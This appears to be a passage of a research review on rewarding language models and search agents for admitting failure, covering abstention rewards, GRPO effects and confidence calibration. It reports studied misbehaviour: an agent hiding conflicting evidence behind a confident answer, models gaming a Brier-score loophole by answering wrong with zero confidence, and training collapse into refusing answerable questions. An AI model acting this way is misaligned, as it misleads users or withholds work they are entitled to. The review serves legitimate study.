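reward = 0.5 × correct + 0.15 × format + 0.05 × length + γ × efficiency

The length term penalizes very long responses. The efficiency term applies only to correct answers and depends on the share of the budget left unused and on how the attempt compares with other correct attempts at the same question. Its weight, γ, is 0.3 times the share of all attempts at that question that were correct, so the incentive to save searches is weak on hard questions.

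With five searches, AnySearch built on Qwen2.5-7B matched the reference answer on 43.1% of questions across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best rival method. On one benchmark, its accuracy kept rising slightly up to eight searches, more than it had in training. The efficiency bonus did little harm. Compared with a version trained without it, AnySearch got 417 questions right that the other version got wrong, and 77 wrong that the other version got right. It had searches left over in only 41 of those 77.

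The AnySearch agent has to end every attempt with an answer to receive the format reward. Answering "not found" earns the same as a wrong guess, while a lucky guess earns at least 0.5 points more, plus an efficiency bonus that is largest if the agent never searched. The agent learns to use its searches well, but its training gives it no reason to admit that they were not enough.

Sun and colleagues give an example of this from Search-R1, one of the agents they compared with their own. The question asked for the religion of the inventor of the polio vaccine, and the agent had three searches. It found that Jonas Salk was born to Jewish immigrants and described himself as a secular humanist. In its reasoning, it noted that the evidence conflicted and that "no budget remains for further verification". It then answered "Secular humanist", while the reference answer was "Jewish". The agent did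 not fabricate its answer, since it had read that description of Salk, but the user would have seen only the answer, with no sign that the evidence conflicted.

### Quitting when the prospects are poor

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, make giving up a proper ending with a value of its own. They studied models solving mathematics problems step by step, without tools. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining is worth r, which the developer chooses. At every token, the model should abstain if

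P(final answer correct, given the text so far) < r

This resembles Chow's rule with partial credit for abstaining, but the model makes the comparison as it works instead of once at the end. Davidov and colleagues prove that if the probability is known exactly, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because the model stops only when continuing has an expected value below r, and it then receives r. The rule also never does worse than deciding whether to abstain before the model starts.

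It can do worse than waiting, however. Suppose the library agent has a 25% chance of finding the year, all of which depends on whether the archive's file opens, and r is 0.3. The rule says to quit, which earns 0.3. If the agent tries the file first and quits only if that fails, it earns

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475

Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting". Their guarantee against rules that decide at a later, fixed point assumes that poor prospects don't recover before then. That may be fair for many flawed proofs, but it is less plausible for search agents, which can go from knowing nothing to having the answer in one turn. An agent version of the rule would need to compare r with the value of searching once more and then deciding, minus a penalty for the search.

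In practice, nobody knows the exact probability, so the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate it from the model's internal activations. They generated complete solutions and labelled every position in each one by whether the final answer was right. The table gives the model's accuracy on the 10% of competition problems it answered when it abstained on the other 90%.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | With the dynamic rule | With the best method that decides at one fixed point |
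|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

These gains are large, but the model gives up many correct answers to get them. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini would normally get 16 right. With the rule, it answers ten and gets about six right, so it abstains on around ten problems it would have solved. When the model abstains less often, it loses fewer correct answers, but its accuracy also rises less. On easy school problems, abstaining on 10% raised accuracy from 87–88% to 92%.

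Asking the models directly whether they could answer correctly worked much less well, and was often no better than never abstaining. A probe that read the activations at the same early points did better, so the activations seem to contain information about a coming failure that is missing from the model's yes-or-no answer. If this is also true of agents, a harness might get earlier warnings from a probe than from the kind of question Lin and colleagues asked.

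Of these three methods, only the one from Davidov and colleagues lets a run end in an honest failure. But the probe, rather than the model, determines when to stop, and the model writes no account of what it tried. The missing account matters little for an abandoned mathematics problem, but an agent usually has partial findings to hand over. Davidov and colleagues did not test agents with tools, so it is unknown how well a probe would detect a failing search.

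## How can "I don't know" be rewarded without the model refusing everything?

One way to make a model admit failure is to reward it for saying "I don't know". If the reward is too low, the admissions disappear during training, as they did for Shi and colleagues, and if it is too high, the model may refuse every question, including ones it could have answered. Refusals can also spread because of the training method rather than the size of the reward. Most of the experiments use short questions that the model answers in a single response, and none involves a turn limit.

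### From examples to rewards

Researchers first tried to teach abstention by example. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer every question in a training set. They added "I am sure" after the reference answers to the questions it got right and "I am unsure" after the others, then trained the model on all of them. On questions that have no answer, such as ones about invented concepts, the trained models declined 87–99% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the same models after ordinary fine-tuning.

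One weakness of this method is that the labels are fixed before training starts, so a question stays labeled "unsure" even if the model could have learned to answer it. The model can also start declining questions on other subjects that it could answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of R-Tuning in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to every question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training, which used factual questions, the model declined 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before.

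Wei and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with a three-valued reward instead. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1, so under Chow's rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on factual questions from CRAG and gave the model retrieved documents to read.

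| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with a right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with the three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-valued reward led to about four fewer right answers and twenty fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On the hardest questions, where almost none of the methods in the study produced a right answer, the model trained with it declined 84.5% of the time. That model still solved 84.6% of the GSM8K problems and declined only 2.7%, so the high refusal rate did not carry over to mathematics.

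### How much should an abstention earn?

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know". Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15% to 34% and cut wrong answers from 27% to 16%. The effect can be much sharper in smaller models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I Don't Know" to each question's four options. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

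If abstaining earns r, answering earns more when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The second column of the table gives this threshold.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
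| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

The zeros in the first row make sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never earns more than guessing.

Granite's blanket refusal in the last row is harder to justify. The model got 47% of the questions right before training, so it very probably had more than a 65% chance on some of them. Refusing everything earns 30 points per hundred questions under this rule. The Granite model trained with a reward of 0 would earn about 32, because it still answers some questions and is usually right. With only around 100 test questions, that difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that refusing everything was not the best policy even under this rule.

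On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite never said "I don't know" with a reward of −0.25, and it got 34% of the problems wrong. Before training it had abstained on only 0.03% of them, so there were almost no abstentions for training to reinforce. Similarly, an agent that never writes a failure report in training would not learn to write one, however large the reward.

Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. When later training gave abstentions a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 26% wrong, and got only 35% right. When the examples instead followed R-Tuning, the abstention rate was very sensitive to this reward, rising from 12% to 81% as the reward rose from −0.75 to −0.25.

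### Why a tiny reward can have a large effect

A developer who worries about too many refusals might make the reward for abstaining very small. With GRPO, this may not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, just as it did for the penalty on unfinished attempts. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention only 0.05. The model attempts a question eight times, answers wrongly seven times and abstains once. The mean reward is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the abstention gets an advantage of

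(0.05 − 0.00625) / 0.0165 ≈ +2.65

A lone right answer among seven wrong ones would get exactly the same advantage, although its reward is twenty times as large.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give the general formula. If a group contains only two different rewards, and a share ρ of the attempts earns the higher one, the advantages are

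higher reward: √((1 − ρ) / ρ)

lower reward: −√(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Neither expression contains the reward values. When every attempt in a group is either wrong or an abstention, it matters only that abstaining earns more than being wrong, so a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer has the same effect as a penalty of 9.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were common early in training. They were the largest kind among the groups that could affect how often the model abstained. Each one reinforced abstention, so the model abstained more under the three-valued reward. In the worst case, with the smallest training batches, it soon abstained on everything. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

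A group with a right answer in it can also reinforce abstention. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This is the intended behavior, since the model should abstain when it is wrong more often than right. But the model could still have learned to answer some of these questions, and it won't if it starts refusing early in training. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, improved from 38.7% to 56.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

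### Learning to answer before learning to abstain

*KARL* makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. If at least one attempt is right, the method assumes the model can answer the question, so right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If no attempt is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The method repeats this check throughout training, so the reward for abstaining on a question can change as the model improves.

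Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which a group with only wrong answers and abstentions does not change the model. The other half use the new reward, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
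|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL is the only one of these methods that gave both models more right answers than before training while still letting them abstain. Whether it beats the three-valued reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right answer does. For Qwen, KARL produced 14.4 more right answers per hundred questions than the three-valued reward, but also 19.1 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. For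 Llama, the break-even point is 1.5 times as much. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first using a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention.

The order of training also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage never restored the behavior because there were no abstentions left to reinforce. Developers who plan to train an agent to succeed first and to report failure later could run into the same problem.

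KARL's test of what a model knows can also mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question will include a correct answer 90% of the time, and every abstention in that group would lose a point. For a guess with a 3% chance of being right, like the library's opening year, eight guesses include a correct answer 22% of the time. The reward would still favour admitting failure on average, but in those groups it would reinforce the lucky guess and penalise the honest abstentions.

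### When nothing pulls the model back

Developers often add a penalty to the training objective to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this penalty can fail when it is most needed to stop a model from refusing everything, even if the model rarely refused before training.

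Let P be the probability that the model answers a question. Training changes P through an internal score v, which can take any value. A high v puts P near 1 and a very negative v puts it near 0. Close to either end, P barely responds to v: a small change in v changes P by only P(1 − P) times as much. The two forces on v are therefore

push from the reward = P(1 − P) × (expected reward for answering)

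pull towards the original model = β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both forces contain the factor P(1 − P), so both vanish as the model stops answering.

If the original model answers 88% of the time, v₀ is about 2. When P has fallen to 50%, v is 0 and the pull back is about 0.5β. When P has fallen to 0.01%, v is about −9.2. The model is much further from where it started, yet the pull is about 0.001β, more than 400 times weaker. By then, the reward for answering easy questions correctly also has little effect.

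In the cases Che and colleagues analyse, the model collapses only if three conditions hold:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, so penalties on hard questions also make the model less willing to answer easy ones.
- Abstaining is something the model does during training, as an alternative to answering.

If each question had its own independent score, the model would learn to answer the ones above the threshold and decline the rest. But language models use the same parameters for every question.

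A developer could easily miss a model's collapse into refusing everything. If the model had been losing points on average, its average reward rises towards zero when it stops answering, so the training curve appears to improve.

A training set with many runs that hit the turn limit could meet the first condition, because most of those runs fail. Ordinary questions can meet it too. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test of obscure knowledge that subtracted as much for a wrong answer as it added for a right one. At least 33 of the somewhat more than 36 publicly available models scored below zero.

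### The threshold moves as well

GRPO adds a separate problem because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the larger penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4.5. Answering then raises the expected reward only if the model is right more than 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of the time. But once answers have become rare, a group of eight will usually contain at most one. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so training favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time.

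If the model would get a question right 60% of the time, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2 points on average under the intended rule, but the average advantage of answering is 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = +0.53. The model therefore learns to answer questions with a 50–82% chance of a right answer, even though the penalty was meant to discourage this. It can also learn to refuse too much overall, because questions below 50% keep lowering the tendency to answer that is shared across questions.

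Che and colleagues calculate that, on questions between 50% and 82%, the answer rate settles at a level that depends mainly on the number of attempts in a group, which is unrelated to how serious an error is. Some training methods discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones, but this doesn't repair the collapse either, because it uses more attempts per training step without changing how far each attempt moves the model.

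### How strong is the evidence for the collapse?

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of questions it could and could not answer, using a method that does not divide by the standard deviation. The model's first token had to be either an answer marker or a refusal marker, so they could directly read its probability of answering. They then tracked 500 separate questions that the model answered well.

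Before training, the median probability of answering these easy questions was essentially 100%. Within ten training steps, it had fallen below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the signals from the reward and the KL penalty were practically zero.

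In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10 and refused nearly everything for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, although its average probability of answering reached only 65%. Recovery is possible, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps to reach it.

These experiments cover two sizes of one model family and short factual questions, and the researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test refusals in the model's own words. The conditions also don't fully predict which models will collapse into refusing everything. Wei and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B, working without retrieved documents, got 31% of the CRAG questions right and 48% wrong before training, so answering lost points on average. Training with the three-valued reward made it cautious but did not cause a collapse.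 It abstained on about two thirds of the questions and still got 25% right. Che and colleagues point out that this training used a penalty of 1, for which GRPO's distorted threshold and the intended one are both 50%.

### Always answer, with a confidence attached

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. After training, the developer picks a threshold, and a program withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it. The model can't learn to refuse everything because it never abstains during training. The developer can also change the threshold without retraining the model.

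This works only if the model reports its confidence honestly. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true probability earns the most on average. A common example is the Brier score. If c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

(Y − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model reports 0.3, the penalty is 0.49 when the answer is right and 0.09 when it is wrong, so the average is

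0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Reporting 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.57, and reporting 0 gives 0.30. No other report does better than 0.3.

Used alone, however, the Brier score has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 has a penalty of exactly zero, which beats the honest 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the ordinary reward for a right answer:

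reward = Y − (Y − c)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, honest reporting now earns p² on average. The 30% answer earns 0.09, while the deliberate error still earns 0, so an honest attempt is never worse. Under this reward, the best policy is provably to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. The proof doesn't carry over to every proper scoring rule. Logarithmic scoring, for example, has no limit on its penalties, so the risk of a large one can outweigh the reward for a right answer.

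In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that models do find the loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different mixtures of the two parts, including on questions whose necessary sources they had sometimes removed. The table shows the model's accuracy on these questions.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
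|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answers plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With the double weight, an honest attempt earns 2p² − p, which is below zero when p is under 50%. A deliberate error earns 0, so the reward favors giving up on the harder questions, where the model's accuracy fell most. By the end of training, models with exploitable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reward had taught them to stop trying, even though the answer looks like an honest admission.

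With equal weights, the incentive to try is also very weak when success is unlikely. A guess with a 3% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.0009, and at zero confidence, becoming slightly more accurate earns practically nothing. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving right answers more weight than the Brier score. Doubling the weight on right answers raises the average reward for the same guess to about 0.03. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best policy and not how strongly training pushes a model towards it.

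### Do the reported confidences mean anything?

Damani and colleagues tested their method, RLCR, on Qwen2.5-7B. They grouped the model's answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. On questions like those in training, the average gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the other training.

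On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 21 points, much smaller than the 46 points after ordinary training. But a user who read "90% confident" could still be badly misled. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

Che and colleagues tested the repair with the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. At the developer's threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 78–81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. They obtained the confidence from a small trained readout of the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a number written by the model would work as well. RLCR did use written numbers.

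*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason to look inside the model. It compared how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters favoured starting an answer or an abstention. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity distinguished these from answerable ones fairly well. Typically, about 5% of the components examined had much of the influence. Some of these acted early in the model's processing and pushed towards answering. Others pushed towards abstaining, but they acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

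Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to read these components, using questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default and produced 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. The improvement carried over to new benchmarks. Like the probe of Davidov and colleagues, such a network could be used to decide when to abstain without training that changes the model's willingness to answer.

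### Can abstaining remain part of training?

He et al. found that a model can learn to abstain if training preserves the size of its rewards. Their method, RLEC, states a confidence target in the prompt, as in the open rubric of Kalai et al., and applies the matching penalty for wrong answers. An earlier team had trained a model this way with GRPO and found that the stated target made no difference. He et al. reproduced that failure and traced it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their original scale.

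They removed the division and kept only the subtraction of the group's mean. But the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points at a target of 0.9 and grows as the target approaches 1, so a few high-target questions can then dominate training. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

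As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the target again made almost no difference. When told to answer everything, the model was about as accurate as one trained only for right answers, so learning to abstain had not reduced its ability much.

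This suggests that developers don't always have to remove abstention from training. But it doesn't refute the collapse result, since Che and colleagues' models collapsed even without the division. RLEC mixed many targets, including low ones at which answering usually gets more reward than abstaining. This may have prevented the conditions that cause the collapse, but neither team ran the other's test.

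RLEC and RLCR performed about equally well. Under a score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones according to the target, RLCR did better with the smaller model and RLEC with a 30-billion-parameter one. Both did badly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, RLEC's answers fell short of the requested accuracy by 37–38 percentage points on average, and RLCR's results were about as poor. The year a small town's library opened is this kind of fact, so a model's confidence in a guess about it might deserve little trust.

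### What an agent's final report would look like

Under the repair, the library agent would end its eighth action with its best answer and a confidence, such as "1912, 3%". A harness with a 75% threshold would withhold the year and report that the agent did not find it. Another user might prefer to see the guess with its 3% confidence. The agent's training would be the same in both cases, and an honest ending would no longer depend on the agent choosing to abstain.

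The same scoring could apply to a claim that a task is finished, with Y set to 1 if the work passes its tests. Suppose an agent runs out of turns with a 10% chance that its program works. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.81 if it reported 95% confidence and 0.09 if it reported 10%. The scoring therefore penalizes a false claim of success even when the agent only implies it by reporting high confidence, provided that the tests can detect the failure.

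However, this method depends on the harness to pass on the model's confidence number. The model learns to always answer, even when its evidence is poor. If the harness or another program drops the number, the user receives "1912" as a plain statement of fact.

A single confidence score also covers only part of a useful failure report. It can show that the year is probably wrong, but not that the library existed by 1931 or that the archive's file would not open. The agent could attach a confidence score to each claim, such as 98% for "existed by 1931" and 3% for "opened in 1912". Training an agent to do this would require a way to check each claim, and Tan and colleagues leave partly correct answers to future work. They also leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or offer a guess with almost no confidence.

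The Brier score also does not measure whether the agent describes its own work truthfully. An agent could report 3% confidence that the year is 1912, be scored as honest about the year, and still claim to have read an archive file it never opened.

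## Does abstention training work for agents that search and act?

An agent can raise its chance of being right by searching, while a model that answers in one response has a roughly fixed chance. An agent's "not found" may therefore follow a thorough search or hardly any. In 2026, several teams trained small search agents to abstain, and the agents gave far fewer wrong answers with little loss of right ones. The teams' main results don't separate the attempts that ran out of turns from the rest.

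### Honest and lazy abstention

An abstention is honest if the agent has made a real attempt and its evidence doesn't support an answer. It is lazy if the agent still had turns and would probably have found the answer by using them. If the library agent stops after one search and replies "not found", the user will wrongly assume that it checked the obvious places. After the eighth action, the agent has no turns left, so the same reply can't be lazy in this sense, although the agent may have wasted its earlier actions.

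Rewarding abstention can discourage agents from searching even when searching carries no penalty. Suppose an agent that searches finds the answer 30% of the time, a guess after a failed search is always wrong, and abstaining earns a reward of 0.5.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Searches, then always answers | 0.30 |
| Abstains without searching | 0.50 |
| Searches, then abstains if it found nothing | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

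Honest abstention earns the most reward, but an agent can only abstain honestly if it can tell a failed search from a successful one. Until it learns to tell them apart, it earns more reward by abstaining immediately than by searching.

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with agents that could search up to three times per question. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards for "I don't know" and averaged the results over four question sets.

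| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 every time | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 if none of the eight attempts was right | 37.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| The full BAPO method | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |

Rewarding abstention only when every attempt failed was not enough, because a model early in training fails on many questions it could learn to answer. BAPO therefore withholds the reward until accuracy stops improving, unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses, in which case it turns the reward on to keep them from disappearing. Later in training, it also withholds the reward when the eight attempts give at least four different answers, since the model may still be exploring.

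To check whether the model was refusing questions it could have answered, the researchers gave the refused questions to a second model trained only for right answers. At 7 billion parameters, the second model failed on 76.7% of them, even with five attempts at each. It got only about 48% of all questions wrong in the main test, so the refusals fell mostly on hard questions. Up to a quarter of the refused questions may have been answerable, though some of the second model's successes could have been lucky guesses.

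### Setting the reward from earlier success

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. Their method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before this training begins, they measure how often an ordinary version of the model answers each question correctly. If that success rate is p, the reward for abstaining starts at

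base reward = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it makes abstention less rewarding, so the agent becomes more willing to answer.

| Earlier success rate | Base reward with γ = 1 | Base reward with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An agent that refuses an easy question therefore gains almost nothing. If its chance of being right were fixed, answering would earn more on average than abstaining when that chance was above 50% with γ = 1, or above about 25% with γ = 0.2. But searching changes the chance. With a base reward of 0.21, the agent should answer if it has found good evidence and abstain if its best guess has a 3% chance of being right.

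The method then corrects the reward according to how often the agent is refusing. The expected refusal rate is the average base reward across the batch of training questions. If the agent refuses more often than that, the reward becomes

base reward − (actual rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate) × (base reward + 1)

Suppose the expected refusal rate is 20% and the base reward for abstaining on a question is 0.21. If the agent refuses 34% of the time, the reward falls to about zero. At 60%, it is about −0.39, lower than the score for a wrong answer. If the agent refuses less often than expected, a similar formula raises the reward, to about 0.61 at a refusal rate of 10%. The researchers smooth the refusal rate over successive batches so that random variation doesn't keep moving the reward.

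This correction probably accounts for much of the effect. With GRPO, only the sign of the abstention reward matters in groups of wrong answers and abstentions, and the correction can make it negative. But the correction depends on the overall refusal rate, not on whether each refusal was honest, so when refusals are too common, it penalises a justified "not enough information" more than an invented answer.

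### What AWA-RL changed

Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. Some versions started with reinforcement learning, while others first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table gives averages over three sets of test questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, abstaining earns 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
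| From scratch, abstaining earns 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| After imitation, abstaining earns 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| After imitation, abstaining earns 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| After imitation, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

A fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the model trained from scratch refuse nearly everything, a collapse that also occurs in question answering. A reward of 0.2 did not cause a collapse when the model was first trained by imitation, perhaps because it could already search well enough to get more reward by answering.

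The best version of AWA-RL raised precision, the share of its answers that were right, from 0.559 to 0.662, while accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Per hundred questions, it gave 2.3 fewer right answers and 15.7 fewer wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. It also gave about four more right answers per hundred questions than the fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of wrong ones. A smaller fixed reward after imitation might have narrowed this gap, but the researchers tested none between 0 and 0.2.

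The averages hide large differences between the three sets of questions. The next table compares the versions trained after imitation.

| Questions | Right: abstaining earns 0 / AWA-RL | Wrong: abstaining earns 0 / AWA-RL | Refused by AWA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.4% / 68.4% | 32.3% / 21.9% | 9.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% / 50.8% | 37.9% / 15.1% | 34.1% |
| MuSiQue | 39.2% / 39.5% | 60.5% / 46.8% | 13.7% |

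All of the accuracy loss came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the agent refused far less often and still got nearly half the questions wrong. Its refusals therefore don't closely follow how likely it is to fail.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had inconsistent effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The model that had first imitated successful searches refused only 1.8%. Its low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure, since the test questions had answers.

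Imitation without reinforcement learning did better than the researchers suggest. When refusals made up 10% of the training examples, the model refused 10.9% of the test questions. It gave 10.4 fewer wrong answers per hundred and only 0.5 fewer right ones. Adding more refusals barely changed how often it refused.

One sample run ends with something close to a good failure report. The agent had to find how many miles of highway a particular city has. It worked out that the city was Nanjing but found only the density of its highways and the number of major roads. In its reasoning, it considered turning the density into a total of 338 km, or about 210 miles, which would have been a fabrication. It then replied "not enough information" and explained which facts it had found and which one was missing.

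The reward for abstaining doesn't depend on that explanation or on how hard the agent searched. A separate reward encourages searching, because a judge model checks whether the documents the agent cites contain the facts needed for the answer. None of the reported comparisons removes this second reward, so its contribution is unknown.

The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also removed training questions that the model failed in every preliminary attempt, although abstention is easiest to justify on those. They acknowledge that the best exponent depends on the data and the starting model.

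The agent had at most 20 turns and 16,384 tokens per question, but the paper doesn't specify how training scored attempts that hit either limit. If those attempts earned 0, the agent had a reason to abstain before its turns ran out. If the researchers masked them, the agent learned nothing from them.

### Waiting for enough evidence

Agents also make the opposite mistake of answering when another step would settle the question. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) train agents to avoid this using reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB). RLVB uses simulated tasks with known rules, so the simulator can calculate after every step which answers the evidence still allows.

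In one task, an object is under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted two cups without finding it, a guess has a 50% chance of being right. RLVB scores guessing at about −7.4 and lifting another cup at about 0, whether or not the guess would have been right. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it considers possible, but the list doesn't affect the reward.

The researchers trained three models that read images and text, and tested them on puzzles, games and simulated kitchen tasks. The table shows how episodes ended for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

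| Ending | Before training | GRPO with an outcome-only reward | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with enough evidence | 11.0% | 9.3% | 36.1% |
| Right, but answered too early | 11.5% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Wrong, answered too early | 74.8% | 77.1% | 32.4% |
| Wrong, despite enough evidence | 1.7% | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| No answer | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

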